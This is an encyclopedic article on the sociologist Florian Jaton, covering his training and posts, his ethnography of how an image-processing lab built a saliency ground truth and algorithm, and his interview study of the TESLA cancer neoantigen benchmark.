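# Florian Jaton: career and research on how algorithms are made

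## Training, university posts and collaborators

Florian Jaton is a sociologist of science and technology, based in Switzerland, who studies how people build algorithms, largely by working beside them. *The Constitution of Algorithms* (Jaton, 2021) loosely defines an algorithm as a computerized method of calculation. Developers build or test an algorithm, or do both, using a ground truth, which is a dataset that pairs input data with the outputs that count as correct. Jaton's best-known claim is that "we get the algorithms of our ground truths", meaning that whoever assembles the dataset determines much of what the algorithm can do, often before anyone has written any of its code.

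To build software that finds faces in photographs, people have to collect photographs and draw a box around every face. The photographs are the inputs, and the boxes are the targets, meaning the outputs that the ground truth records as correct. Developers use some of these pairs to build the algorithm and keep the rest for testing. In a test, the software draws its own boxes on photographs it has not yet processed, and it scores well if they match the hand-drawn ones. The people drawing the boxes have to decide which faces count, such as whether to include one on a poster or one half hidden by a hat. If they leave out faces on posters, software that boxes one is counted as wrong, and its developers will try to stop it from doing so. Jaton calls all this work ground-truthing, including the earlier decisions about which problem to solve and which photographs to collect.

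Jaton works in science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make scientific knowledge and technical devices. STS researchers treat a finding or a machine as the product of particular people's work in a particular place, which an outsider can observe. In the late 1970s and 1980s, they therefore developed the laboratory study, in which a sociologist or anthropologist spends months or years in a laboratory recording what scientists do all day, much as an ethnographer would in a village. The most famous example, *Laboratory Life* (1979) by Bruno Latour and Steve Woolgar, draws on Latour's two years in a Californian biology laboratory. Jaton used the same method in a computer science laboratory.

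### From architects to algorithms

Jaton studied philosophy, mathematics, literature and political science before the doctorate, according to *Florian Jaton*, a staff profile from the Geneva Graduate Institute. Jaton's master's thesis in political science, titled in English "Ethnography of an architectural project. An actor-network experiment", was already an ethnography of people designing something. The University of Lausanne gave it a faculty award in 2013, partly for "the inventiveness of the presentation".

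Actor-network theory is an approach within STS that Latour helped to found. Its followers trace the links between particular people and things, count the things as participants, and distrust explanations that start from large forces such as "society" or "economic rationality". Jaton kept to this approach in the later work on algorithms, as one of the book's opening examples shows. Sharp stones on Mars were wearing down the wheels of NASA's Curiosity rover, so in June 2017 NASA put into operation a new driving algorithm that used navigation camera data to adjust the rover's speed and cut the load on some wheels by up to 20 percent. For Jaton, the stones and cameras belong in the sociological account along with the engineers and the algorithm, because each of them affects what happens next. Jaton does grant that algorithms are unusual in how quickly they travel and form new connections, compared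 with stones or batteries.

Jaton became interested in algorithms in the year of the award. In a 2022 interview with the anthropologist Ilana Gershon, Jaton recalled finding a large and mostly critical literature on how algorithms affect people's lives. In *L'assemblée des algorithmes*, a review of Jaton's book, Alexandre (2021) similarly writes that since the jurist Lawrence Lessig coined the phrase "code is law" in 2000, many writers had argued that automated data processing was replacing law and politics.

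Jaton thought these critics had done valuable work by making algorithms a matter of public concern, and he called Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015) masterful. But he objected that they stressed the opacity of algorithms and made them seem abstract, as if they were just remote software and difficult equations. "How indeed to act against abstract, floating, and obscure entities?" he asked Gershon. He thought more denunciation of this kind could even do harm by making algorithms seem impossible to grasp.

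Jaton attributed the problem to the critics' method. They worked from their offices and studied reports, finished software and academic papers, from which the makers of an algorithm have already removed the traces of how they built it. Someone who watched the work as it happened, as Latour, Michael Lynch and Lucy Suchman had watched scientists and engineers, would find that algorithms are material things made in specific places, and that other people could have some influence on them. Jaton's reason for studying how they are made was therefore political as well as scholarly, because he wanted to offer "new levers of action" to people who contest the effects of algorithms.

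It is debatable whether one needs those levers. A journalist or a court can show that an algorithm treats one group worse than another by comparing its outputs, without access to the people who built it. Jaton's case is strongest where such a comparison falls short, because it doesn't show which decision produced the disparity or who could have decided otherwise. Jaton also told Gershon that studying documents from a distance remains important.

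Jaton gave this account nine years later, when he had a finished book to explain, but an article from the middle of his doctorate supports it. In *Unfolding frictions in database projects*, Jaton and Vinck (2016) sorted earlier research on databases into four strands, including one on how databases affect society and another on how people put them together. According to their summary, scholars in the strand on how databases are put together hold that one can infer little from effects and should document the construction instead. The journal issue that their article introduces takes this approach.

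Jaton also needed a laboratory willing to take in a sociologist. Computer scientists at a polytechnic near the University of Lausanne shared some of the frustration with the public debate and saw a chance to show their daily work more realistically. They let Jaton join them as a participant observer for two years. Hosts who care how they are portrayed can both help and constrain an ethnographer, but Jaton maintains that the arrangement left room for critical views.

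### Degrees and posts

According to the University of Lausanne when the book came out, Jaton wrote the doctorate in social sciences between two of its research groups: the LADHUL, which works on digital culture and the digital humanities, and the STS Lab. The Swiss National Science Foundation, the country's main public research funder, funded it with a doctoral grant. In the book's acknowledgements, Jaton calls this "a risky investment" because the project was basic research somewhere between philosophy and computer science.

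Jaton spent a year of the doctorate, from 2016 to 2017, at the EVOKE Lab and Studio of the University of California, Irvine. Colleagues there helped with three of the book's six chapters, including one on the mathematician John von Neumann and the early "electronic brains". Jaton also found crucial references in the University of California's libraries.

Jaton was due to defend his thesis at the University of Lausanne on 6 November 2017. It already had the title of his later book, *The Constitution of Algorithms. Ground-Truthing, Programming, Formulating*. The university's notice of the defence, *Soutenance de la thèse de M. Florian Jaton* (2017), lists Dominique Vinck of its Institute of Social Sciences as thesis director and a professor at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, as co-director. The jury also included Geoffrey Bowker, from Irvine, and David Pontille,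 of the École des Mines in Paris.

Jaton then held a postdoctoral post at Pontille's research centre, the Centre de Sociologie de l'Innovation, where Latour and others had developed actor-network theory. During the post, held with a second grant from the Swiss National Science Foundation, Jaton turned what the book's acknowledgements describe as "a cumbersome thesis" into a book. Jaton gives no dates for the stay, but it must fall between the defence and January 2021, when MIT Press published the book. The Société Académique Vaudoise, a Swiss academic society, supported Jaton for the last three months of 2018.

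By early 2022 Jaton was back in Lausanne at the STS Lab. Jaton is called a "Postdoctoral Researcher" in the University of Lausanne's *The Constitution of Algorithms* (2022), which advertised a podcast about the book, and in the Platform Economies Research Network's *The Constitution of Algorithms with Florian Jaton*, which advertised a public conversation. For a talk that March, the University of Lausanne used the title "senior researcher and lecturer" and mentioned that Jaton had also done research on algorithmic finance and personalised medicine. These notices are only weeks apart, so the difference in title probably doesn't reflect a promotion. The lab was still listing Jaton's work in April 2023, when the University of Lausanne listed a piece for general readers on the blog of the Swiss Academy of Humanities and Social Sciences.

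It is unclear which post Jaton holds now. The Geneva Graduate Institute, a university specialising in international relations and development, lists Jaton as a research associate at its Tech Hub and a guest teacher on its master's programme in international and development studies. The profile is undated and does not mention EPFL. *Ground truths and the epistemology of AI*, by Tempini, Savolainen and colleagues, gives Jaton's affiliation as EPFL, without a department or job title. It is the programme entry for a September 2026 conference panel that Jaton helped to organise. EPFL is the most recent dated affiliation, but Jaton may hold both posts or may have left one for the other.

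### Collaborators

Vinck, whom Jaton thanks as "my mentor", was Jaton's thesis director and is also a co-author. During Jaton's doctorate, the two ran a special issue of the *Revue d'anthropologie des connaissances*, a French journal on the anthropology of knowledge. In *Ce que les data font faire aux SHS (et vice-versa)*, they invited papers on what happens when scholars in the humanities and social sciences put their material into databases. The idea came from a two-year research seminar where colleagues had discussed their own database projects, most of which turned out to have caused quarrels.

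Their introduction to the issue opens with a case close to what Jaton later wrote about ground truths. The historian David Hamidovic wanted to learn about the scribes who wrote the Dead Sea Scrolls, a corpus of about 950 manuscripts from roughly the third century BCE to the first century CE. Scribes of that period added to the texts they copied and rearranged them. A historian might therefore be able to profile individual scribes from their turns of phrase and the curves of their letters, and machine learning could do this with some statistical rigour.

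First, however, somebody had to build a database of digitised characters to train the algorithm. The historian could not easily judge what the computer scientists' proposals would later rule out, and the computer scientists could not foresee how their database model might affect the practice of history. Mistakes at this stage could prove too expensive for either side to correct. Jaton and Vinck observed that in many such projects the hired computer scientist ends up choosing the database management system, and that this choice can quickly become irreversible. They also noticed that scholars who use a database rarely want to think about its design or upkeep. Its usefulness seems to depend partly on their not having to.

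The two wrote together again in 2023, this time on the politics of algorithms. *Politicizing Algorithms by Other Means* starts from Latour's political writings, according to the University of Lausanne's abstract. Jaton also edited a journal issue on AI with another collaborator, Philippe Sormani.

Bowker has been more of a sponsor. With Susan Leigh Star, Bowker had studied how classification systems leave some people and things out of sight, research that Jaton and Vinck discussed in their 2016 article. Jaton writes that the year in California would have been impossible without Bowker, who believed in the project "from the very beginning". Bowker then sat on the thesis jury and wrote the foreword to the book. The foreword argues that social scientists often fail to understand the technical stakes of algorithms, while computer scientists miss the social ones, and it credits Jaton for going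 where the work is done. This praise carries less weight than an outsider's would, because Bowker had examined the thesis and supported the project.

Bowker was also a discussant for the 2026 panel, which Jaton convened with Niccolò Tempini and James Lowe of the University of Exeter, Benedetta Catanzariti of the University of Edinburgh, and Laura Savolainen. The convenors accepted papers on ground truths in the French justice system, music recommendation and the reading of newborns' brain signals, among other settings. One contributor who had done fieldwork in a Japanese robotics laboratory had often heard there that "ground truth is a thing of the past", because the laboratory was moving to systems that learn without labelled data. The contributor doubted this, arguing that the judgements about what counts as true have moved into the mathematics of the system, where social scientists find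 them harder to examine.

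## Fieldwork in an image-processing laboratory and the book drawn from it

The laboratory that let Jaton in specialised in computational photography, a field in which researchers treat a digital picture as a grid of numbers and design calculations to run on it. It had between ten and sixteen members, most of them doctoral students trying to publish papers about new algorithms. Jaton calls it "the Lab" and refers to its members by their initials.

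Accounts of how long Jaton stayed in the laboratory differ. *We get the algorithms of our ground truths* (Jaton, 2017) gives November 2013 to December 2015, about two years. In the book, he counts two and a half years, up to March 2016. The later months matter because he was still following programming work then. The publisher's summary of the book advertises a "four-year ethnographic study", but that was the length of his whole doctoral project, including time spent elsewhere.

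Jaton arrived with no experience of computer science. The Lab gave him a desk and an account on its system, and he had to present his work to the other members every semester, as they did. He took courses in signal processing and Python programming so that he could talk to colleagues about what mattered to them. He left with about a thousand pages of handwritten notes, two thousand text files and hundreds of recordings. He also conducted 25 interviews, but found them less valuable than conversations over coffee or at the pub.

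Jaton thinks a university laboratory of this size is close to the companies whose algorithms people argue about. In November 2015, for example, a former member who had joined Instagram came back to talk about the company's new browsing system, whose main components came from a 2014 academic conference paper. Jaton grants, though, that a published algorithm changes a good deal before it becomes a product.

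### How saliency became measurable

The director assigned Jaton to a project on saliency detection, which means finding the parts of a picture that draw the eye. Such software could automatically crop photographs, fit them to small screens or compress them. The idea came from psychologists and neurobiologists who were trying to explain how the brain copes with more visual data than it can process. They proposed that a fast process first picks out conspicuous things, such as strong colour contrasts, whatever the person is doing.

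Computer scientists struggled to test software that detects what catches the eye in a photograph, because people often disagree about this, though they largely agree on where the faces are. When Laurent Itti, Christof Koch and Ernst Niebur tried an early saliency algorithm on ordinary photographs in 1998, they conceded that they had no "objective reference" to compare its results with. Without a ground truth, nobody could show that one algorithm was better than another, and few people in image processing worked on the topic.

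In 2007 Tie Liu and colleagues got round the difficulty by narrowing the question. They asked which single object in a picture stands out, and they built a ground truth to match:

1. They collected 130,099 pictures from internet forums and search engines, and kept the 20,840 that, in their judgement, contained only one salient object.
2. Three people drew a rectangle around that object in each picture. Liu and colleagues kept a picture if its three rectangles had at least 80 percent of their pixels in common, which left about 13,000.
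3. They took 5,000 of these at random and had nine more people draw rectangles. The average of the nine became the target for that picture.

Jaton describes the result as a "constructed social agreement", and the numbers support this description. About nine in ten pictures were excluded before the final labelling, either because they had several candidate objects or because the labellers disagreed. The agreement among the nine labellers is therefore due in large part to the choice of pictures.

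Liu and colleagues used 3,000 pictures to design an algorithm and 4,000 others to test it. For the first time, they could also score two older algorithms on ordinary photographs. They then put the ground truth online, so other laboratories could compete on it if they accepted its definition of saliency.

The shape of the targets also affected which algorithm scored best. In 2008 Zheshen Wang and Baoxin Li pointed out that an algorithm tracing the exact outline of an object would score worse against a rectangle than one that produced a rough box. When they redrew the targets for 300 of the pictures as outlines, the more exact algorithm scored higher.

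### The Group's own ground truth

Jaton followed two doctoral students and a postdoctoral researcher, whom he calls the Group, from their first meeting in the Lab's cafeteria on 7 November 2013. The Group had three complaints about existing saliency algorithms. The algorithms gave no special weight to faces, which people notice at once, and they worked only on simple pictures of one or two objects. They also classed everything as either salient or not, whereas the Group wanted degrees of salience, so that one face could rank above another, and that face above a chair.

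No existing ground truth contained targets of this kind, so the Group had to make one. It could afford to because companies now offered crowdsourcing, in which many people do small paid tasks online. If enough people labelled each picture, the Group could give higher values to the things more of them picked out.

The Group first needed pictures, and by December it had 800, mostly from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Of these, 632 included faces. One of the students, BJ, recognised some of the players in a basketball photograph and wanted to avoid using it, since workers might label a face because they knew it. The postdoc, CL, agreed that fame probably makes a face more important but preferred not to model that. The Group had decided that its algorithm would not deal with fame.

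The Group also had to decide what to ask the workers to draw. Outlines would have been ideal for the targets, but GY, the other student, expected workers to draw them badly, or too slowly and expensively, so he proposed rectangles. He thought people differed over which things are salient, but hardly at all over where those things end. "Nobody will come and say 'No! The tree ends here!'" he told the others. The Lab could therefore add the outlines itself.

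Thirty paid workers began drawing rectangles in January 2014 and had produced tens of thousands by February. The crowdsourcing cost about $950, so the workers earned on average no more than $32 each. In a passage that appears in the book but not in the article, Jaton compares this kind of labour to the piecework that textile manufacturers once sent out to women and children in the countryside. He notes that workers get nothing for tasks the client rejects and usually cannot appeal. He calls these people workers, though the Group often called them "users".

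The Group then turned the rectangles into targets. It overlaid all the rectangles for each picture to make a "weight map" of how many workers had marked each part, and used a standard formula to remove the parts that few had marked. Group members cut out the contours of the remaining objects and faces by hand, and gave each shape the average weight of its region. Jaton wrote in the article that the cutting took a week, but in the book he says that it took two and that he and BJ did it. He therefore made some of the targets he was studying, which gave him close knowledge of the work but meant that he was not just an observer.

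The Group did not have its ground truth until March 2014, after about four months. It randomly selected 250 pictures for training, or 200 according to the book, and kept the rest for testing. It spent almost a month finding mathematical features that connected the training pictures to their targets and writing them as code.

### The rejected paper

Researchers usually score such algorithms by precision and recall. Jaton explains both with an invented example in which an algorithm marks 42 things in a set of pictures. Of these, 30 are targets and 12 are false alarms. The algorithm misses another 18 targets.

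- Precision is the share of the marked things that are targets: 30/42 = 0.71.
- Recall is the share of all the targets that the algorithm finds: 30/48 = 0.62.

Jaton's definition of recall in the article's main text repeats the definition of precision, but his arithmetic is right. The two measures need to be considered together because an algorithm that marks everything has perfect recall but very low precision. Both also depend on what the people who made the ground truth counted as targets. If they had included six of the false alarms, the same algorithm would have scored 0.86 and 0.67.

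The Group's algorithm clearly beat all the published algorithms it was compared with on the Group's own ground truth. The Group submitted these results to an important European conference and learned on 19 June 2014 that the three reviewers had rejected the paper. The reviewers found the technical work sound but doubted the usefulness of adding faces. They mainly objected that the Group had tested its algorithm only on a ground truth it had made itself, and all three asked for results on existing ones.

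BJ told Jaton that such tests made "no sense". Most of the older datasets had no more than ten pictures with faces, and their pictures typically showed a car or a bird in the middle. The datasets were online, so the tests would have been easy to run. Jaton writes that the Group did not run them mainly because its algorithm would have lost to those designed for the older datasets. He concludes that two algorithms derived from ground truths with different targets are "not commensurable", meaning that one can call them different but cannot say which is better.

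Nobody ran the tests, so the defeat is Jaton's inference. It is plausible, because an algorithm designed to find several faces in a crowded picture has no obvious advantage on a picture of a single bird. His conclusion is more doubtful. The Group had tested its rivals on a ground truth they were not designed for and presented the result as a victory. If scores of this kind cannot rank algorithms, that victory did not show much either. Jaton comes close to saying this when he suggests that the Group's mistake was to present a new definition of the problem as an improvement in performance.

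The reviewers also had a good reason for their request, because results on other people's pictures show potential users how far a method works beyond the kind of picture its designers collected. Such tests were normal in the field. A 2013 comparison that Jaton reproduces scores the competing algorithms on three ground truths. He could answer that those three shared much the same idea of saliency, and he does accept rankings of algorithms based on "very similar" ground truths. But a low score would still have been informative, because it would have shown how much performance users lost on ordinary pictures in exchange for better results with faces. One reviewer asked for separate results for pictures with and without faces. The Group could have provided some of these from its own data, since 168 of its 800 pictures had no faces.

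A year later the Group submitted the same ground truth and algorithm to a smaller conference. This time it stressed the ground truth and presented the algorithm as one possible use of it. The paper won the best short paper award. The award fits Jaton's interpretation of the rejection, but the smaller conference may also have been less selective.

### Two views of an algorithm

Jaton draws two ways of looking at algorithms from the project, which he considers complementary. In the "axiomatic" view, which computer science textbooks take, an algorithm is a set of instructions for solving a given problem in the best possible way. Someone applying this view to the Group's algorithm would ask whether the Group had chosen good mathematical features and written efficient code.

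In the "problem-oriented" view, an algorithm is a set of instructions for retrieving what particular people have decided to count as the right outputs. Someone who takes this view would ask who chose the pictures, what the Group told the workers to mark, and why fame did not count. Jaton calls the process of settling such questions problematization. He thinks it could include more people, such as psychologists, linguists, artists and activists who have spent years on the subject. That would be easier than involving them in the mathematics, since an outsider can have a useful opinion about whether a famous face should count.

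The axiomatic view is still necessary, because a ground truth leaves much about an algorithm undecided. In the 2013 comparison, the algorithms' average time per picture ranged from 0.002 to about 40 seconds, although they all performed the same task. Jaton warns against reducing algorithms to their ground truths, and he usually qualifies his famous sentence with "to a certain extent".

It is also unclear how many algorithms the sentence covers. Jaton cites other scholars' research on climate models, spam filters and high-speed trading, where developers also rely on collections of past data to set up and check their algorithms. But some algorithms don't need a ground truth. The correct output of a program that sorts names alphabetically is fixed by definition, so nobody has to label examples first. In the book, Jaton says it would be "unwise" at this stage to claim a property common to all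 algorithms, and suggests only that ground truths underlie many of them.

### Programming and formulating

The article is mostly about how the ground truth was made. Jaton covers this again in the first part of the book, then discusses programming and formulating, which the article treats only briefly. He stresses that the three activities happened together in the Lab and influenced one another, and that other researchers may identify others.

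Jaton uses "programming" to mean writing lists of instructions that a computer can carry out. He argues that scholars have rarely watched people do it, and he traces this partly to the 1940s, when the US Army paid for an electronic computer, ENIAC, to calculate tables telling gunners how to aim new weapons. ENIAC was meant to perform 5,000 operations a second, far too many for instructions on punched cards to keep up with, so its operators had to set up each calculation by hand with wires, switches and dials. They worked from diagrams that were hard to read and prone to error. In 1945 von Neumann's influential report on ENIAC's planned successor presented the computer as a device that turns inputs into outputs without human help. Jaton believes that this description, which left out the people who made computers work, helped to hide programming.

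Cognitive scientists later studied programming, but Jaton thinks their explanations were circular. They treated the mind as a kind of computer, so they explained how people write programs by supposing that there were other programs in their heads. Jaton wanted instead to describe what programmers do at their desks. He asked for help at a Lab meeting in September 2015 and followed several episodes of programming between then and February 2016.

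Jaton distinguishes three kinds of practice in programming. Programmers align written traces, such as numbers and lines of code, with one another, find ways around obstacles, and imagine scenarios they want to bring about. He regards the last as the emotional side of programming. He thinks constantly switching between the three may be what makes programming both difficult and fascinating. He also questions the common idea that programming is problem-solving, suggesting that a programmer "may never solve any problem".

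The saliency project has a simple example of such work. To collect the rectangles, the Group needed a web page where workers could draw them and a way to save the coordinates on the Lab's server. This took seven scripts in three languages, totaling about 700 lines according to the book and 1,000 according to the article. The Group's members were at ease with numerical software but had not trained as web designers, and GY complained that the scripts were a "real pain". The code was not part of the algorithm, but the Group needed it to create the algorithm's targets.

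Jaton's own code shows why it can help to watch programmers closely. He prints a short Python script that he says lists every file in his notes that contains both "ground truth" and "NK", a colleague's initials. As printed, the script would list every file containing "NK", whether or not the file mentioned ground truths, because Python reduces the two joined phrases to the second one. A mistake like this produces no error message, so the programmer notices it only by comparing the list with what it should contain.

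Formulating means turning things into forms that mathematicians already know how to handle, so that a calculation can lead from the inputs to the targets. A digital camera, for example, records a face as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers between 0 and 255 for its red, green and blue, so one can apply linear algebra to the picture. The Group then looked in its training pictures for quantities that tended to go with the targets. It chose quantities with names such as "element uniqueness" and "spatial compactness", which roughly suggest how much a patch differs from the rest of the picture and how tightly it holds together. The code combined these quantities to give values close but not identical to the targets.

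Jaton sees machine learning as a costly attempt to automate this step. The Group looked for the connecting quantities itself, whereas a learning system finds them by calculation, using examples that someone still has to supply.

Jaton acknowledges that because his close description of even a minor piece of work can take up a dozen pages, the book has room for only a few cases. The book also leaves aside what algorithms do once they are in use and how people maintain them. His main case is an academic prototype, so the book cannot show how much of a ground truth's influence remains when a company turns an algorithm into a product.

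Reviewers liked the book's attention to hidden work. The Next Web (2022), a technology news site, presented the three activities to general readers and stressed that much of the work of making algorithms usually goes unnoticed. Alexandre places the book between ethnography, the history of computing and the philosophy of science, and credits Jaton with shedding light on the "black boxes" that steer financial decisions and love lives, though the algorithm Jaton followed most closely looked for faces and objects in photographs from Flickr.

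## How a cancer research consortium built a benchmark for AI

Jaton's second main study, *Groundwork for AI* (2023), reconstructs the work of the Tumor Neoantigen Selection Alliance (TESLA), a consortium that ran from 2016 to 2020. Its organisers wanted to create a benchmark, a shared ground truth on which researchers score and rank competing algorithms. The algorithms in this case predict which parts of a patient's tumour the immune system could recognise and attack. This ground truth cost millions of dollars, unlike the cheap saliency dataset.

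### Neoantigens and the need to predict them

Cells break down their proteins and display some of the fragments on their surface, where T-cells, a type of immune cell, can detect them. A mutation in a tumour may lead its cells to make an altered protein, and the fragments of that protein that occur nowhere else in the body are called neoantigens. T-cells that recognise a neoantigen may kill the cells displaying it, and they should spare healthy tissue, which doesn't display it. A neoantigen is immunogenic if it can provoke an immune response.

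Jaton describes two experimental treatments that use neoantigens. In one, doctors take T-cells from the patient's blood and genetically alter their receptors to respond to a chosen neoantigen. In the other, doctors select T-cells that already seem likely to recognise the patient's neoantigens, grow large numbers of them and put them back. Other researchers are working on vaccines with the same aim. All these treatments need a target. A list of targets from earlier patients is little help because each patient has a different set of neoantigens, as Zhao, Wei and Zhang (2025) explain in *Computational methods and data resources for predicting tumor neoantigens*.

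Researchers can rarely find neoantigens by examining the tumour directly, because the surface of a tumour cell carries hundreds of thousands of other fragments. Instead, they sequence DNA from the tumour and from healthy tissue and look for differences. RNA sequences show which mutated genes the tumour is using. An algorithm then estimates which altered fragments the tumour displays and which of these fragments T-cells would recognise. A tumour can have hundreds of mutations but few useful targets, so the algorithm has to discard most candidates.

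By 2016 many teams had written such algorithms, but they had no common data to test them on. A biostatistician told Jaton that "you could only self-assess your model". The reviewers who rejected the saliency paper had made much the same complaint.

### A study based on interviews

Jaton drew on a literature review and 12 semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer prepares questions but can depart from them. The interviewees were bioinformaticians, who use computers to analyse biological data, and all had taken part in TESLA. Jaton had spent a long period on site in the image-processing laboratory, but he did not do so for this study.

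The evidence is therefore weaker than in the first study, and Jaton's own objection to working from finished papers applies to it. He relied on the consortium's paper for many details of TESLA's procedure and on interviewees' memories for much of the rest. The interviews supplied details that scientific papers tend to omit, such as the cost of the laboratory tests, but Jaton could not watch anyone carry out those tests or deal with an unclear result. The tests determined which answers would count as correct, and immunologists ran them, whereas Jaton's interviewees worked on the computing side.

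### Who organised the competition

Jaton presents TESLA as a project of the Parker Institute for Cancer Immunotherapy, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco set up in 2016 by Sean Parker, a founder of Napster and the first president of Facebook. Parker gave it $240 million according to Jaton, or $250 million according to the Cancer Research Institute's press release, *An Initiative Led by Parker Institute for Cancer Immunotherapy and Cancer Research Institute*. The Parker Institute coordinated research at six established American cancer centres. Jaton thinks a benchmark suited it for strategic as well as scientific reasons, since researchers who wanted to prove that their algorithms worked would have to use a benchmark with the institute's name on it.

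This is plausible, but the Parker Institute did not act alone. The Cancer Research Institute, a New York charity founded in 1953, says in *CRI and PICI Collaboration Reveals Path for Improving Personalized Immunotherapies* that it conceived the project jointly with the Parker Institute and Sage Bionetworks, a non-profit in Seattle. BioCentury's news item on the launch, *Parker Institute, CRI form neoantigen initiative*, also describes a partnership, with Sage managing the data. The Cancer Research Institute was long established and had less need to make its name through a benchmark, so the Parker Institute's ambition as a newcomer can explain only part of the project.

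The organisers chose the "challenge", a format that bioinformaticians knew well. In a challenge, teams run their algorithms on the same data, and the organisers compare the results with correct answers that only they know. In TESLA, however, nobody knew the correct answers at the start, so the organisers planned to collect the teams' predictions, test them in the laboratory and use the test results as the benchmark's ground truth.

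### From sequence data to 37 neoantigens

Two of the Parker Institute's partners, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the University of California, Los Angeles, provided tissue from patients who had agreed to let their genomic data be reused. In autumn 2017 the organisers put DNA and RNA sequences from the patients' tumours and healthy tissue on Sage's online platform. They also supplied each patient's tissue type, which affects the fragments that the patient's cells can display. Jaton counts nine patients with advanced melanoma or lung cancer. The organisers' conference abstract, *Strategies to improve the sensitivity and ranking ability of neoantigen prediction methods* (Comin-Anduix, Hubbard-Lucey and colleagues, 2020), reports six tumours, three of each kind. Jaton's figure may include patients whose samples the organisers used for a later check.

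Free data of this quality attracted 28 teams from universities and companies, which had six weeks to return a spreadsheet of ranked candidates. Twenty-five met the deadline. The press release mentions 36 teams, perhaps because it includes groups that contributed in other ways. Some teams sent 50 candidates and others up to 100,000, and the lists had little in common. Comin-Anduix and colleagues found that the teams' different ways of detecting mutations could not fully explain the small overlap, so the teams must also have disagreed about which mutations matter.

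The organisers could not afford to test every candidate the teams proposed. As far as possible, they kept each team's top five and added those that appeared most often in the teams' top 50s, which gave them 608 candidates. Some participants complained to the organisers that this left out promising candidates they had proposed because too few other teams had listed them.

The complaint points to a limitation of the benchmark that Jaton does not explore. The organisers tested only candidates that existing algorithms had ranked highly, so the results show how often those rankings were wrong but do not cover neoantigens that all the algorithms missed. If a later algorithm finds one of these, the benchmark cannot be used to confirm it.

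Two kinds of laboratory test followed. One measured how well each candidate binds to the MHC, the molecule that displays fragments on a cell's surface. The other checked whether T-cells bind to the candidate when the MHC holds it. Each candidate required about ten samples and equipment that even the partner hospitals lacked, so the organisers brought in specialists at Washington University and the Netherlands Cancer Institute. Jaton's interviewees estimated that the tests took about six months and cost $5 million to $10 million. That is roughly $8,000 to $16,000 per candidate.

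Thirty-seven of the 608 candidates passed, or about 6 percent. Wells, Dang and colleagues published the results in *Cell* in October 2020, in *Key Parameters of Tumor Epitope Immunogenicity Revealed Through a Consortium Approach Improve Neoantigen Prediction*. They also used the results to work out what distinguishes the candidates that T-cells recognise. Such candidates tended, for example, to bind strongly to the MHC and to come from highly active genes. A model built on features like these filtered out 98 percent of the failures with a precision above 0.70. If its precision on the 608 candidates were exactly 0.70, the model would have kept about 38, of which some 27 were right, and missed about ten of the 37 that passed. The consortium then checked its findings on another 310 candidates.

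Jaton concentrates on the 37 successes, which he calls the targets of the ground truth. But developers also need the 571 failures, as examples of wrong answers.

### The dispute over measurement

Biologists' understanding of neoantigens changed while the consortium was working. In 2021 Westcott and colleagues, whom Jaton quotes, objected that TESLA and similar studies had looked for reactions from T-cells already present in the patients' blood or tumours. In advanced cancer these T-cells often work badly, so a test may find no reaction to a neoantigen that healthy T-cells would attack. Treatment might also activate T-cells that the tests overlooked.

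One of Jaton's interviewees, a bioinformatician who contributed to TESLA, raised a different problem. Even if a laboratory finds that a neoantigen is immunogenic, "it's not necessarily a clinically effective target". Jaton treats both points as signs of a mismatch between laboratories and patients' bodies, but they affect different parts of the benchmark. If Westcott and colleagues are right, some of the 571 failures should have passed, and developers who train an algorithm on them teach it to reject good targets. The bioinformatician's point applies to the 37 successes, which may be immunogenic but of no use to a patient.

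The same bioinformatician was still using the data and called it "an important benchmark". Jaton gives several reasons why it stayed in use despite the doubts. There was no other large ground truth for the problem, and replacing it would have meant repeating the expensive tests. No standard test yet took the new findings into account. The organisers had also followed the best methods available when they began, so users had grounds to trust the result. Jaton sums this up by extending his best-known sentence, writing that if we get the algorithms of our ground truths, "we get the ground truths of our organizations and metrological equipment". By metrological equipment he means measuring instruments and procedures.

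Jaton goes further and calls TESLA an act of "faith and power" that tends to stifle the other picture of neoantigens emerging from basic research. His evidence is thin. The critics published their objections within a year or two, and the bioinformatician accepted them and wanted new tests to separate the immunogenic neoantigens from the clinically effective ones. People can recognize a benchmark's faults and still use it because they have nothing better. Jaton is more cautious near the end of the article, where he only asks whether the benchmark might encourage researchers to play down awkward results.

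### Whether AI in medicine needs such benchmarks

Jaton concludes from the case that enforcing limited ground truths is "a necessary condition" for AI in personalised medicine. A single case cannot establish such a general claim. TESLA's history also counts against the strongest reading of it, because the teams had working algorithms before the benchmark existed but lacked a way to show whose was better.

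There is much better support for the narrower claim that researchers need a shared reference to compare algorithms, and that any reference they can feasibly build will leave things out. Waiting to see which algorithm's targets help patients in clinical trials would be slow, and researchers would still have to decide what counts as helping.

"Enforcing" also seems too strong. The organisers gave the data away, and Jaton gives no example of a regulator or funder who made anyone use it, although Daniel Wells, who co-led TESLA, did say in the Cancer Research Institute's press release that the aim was for its data to become "the reference standard". Jaton's evidence that researchers valued the data comes largely from people who helped make it.

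The field was also less dependent on TESLA than Jaton feared. Within a year of his article, researchers had other large collections of test results. *IMPROVE*, a 2024 paper on a new prediction model, uses tests of 17,500 candidates from 70 patients. T-cells recognised 467 of the candidates, which is more than 12 times as many confirmed neoantigens as TESLA had. *A large-scale study of peptide features defining immunogenicity of cancer neo-epitopes* (Wan, Koşaloğlu-Yalçın and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a database that gathers results from published papers. Two of its four authors, Zeynep Koşaloğlu-Yalçın and Bjoern Peters, had also co-written the TESLA paper, so taking part in the consortium did not tie them to its benchmark. Both projects still rely on laboratory tests of immune response, and a larger dataset does not by itself resolve the objections to those tests.

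It is less clear how much developers still used TESLA's benchmark in 2025 and 2026, but the problem it addressed remains. *Accelerating Neoantigen Discovery*, a 2025 paper on another prediction tool, describes a "high false-positive rate" in current methods. According to *Current landscape and future directions of neoantigen vaccines*, a 2026 review, newer algorithms have moved from predicting MHC binding alone to combining many features, an approach TESLA's results also favoured.

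### Making unlike things comparable

Jaton's article appeared in an issue of *Social Studies of Science* that he edited with Philippe Sormani. In their introduction, *Enabling 'AI'* (2023), they put "AI" in quotation marks, set aside the question of whether it exists, and propose to treat it as a vast effort at commensuration. The sociologists Espeland and Stevens, in *Commensuration as a Social Process*, define commensuration as comparing different entities by a common metric and analyse it as a form of power as well as a convenience.

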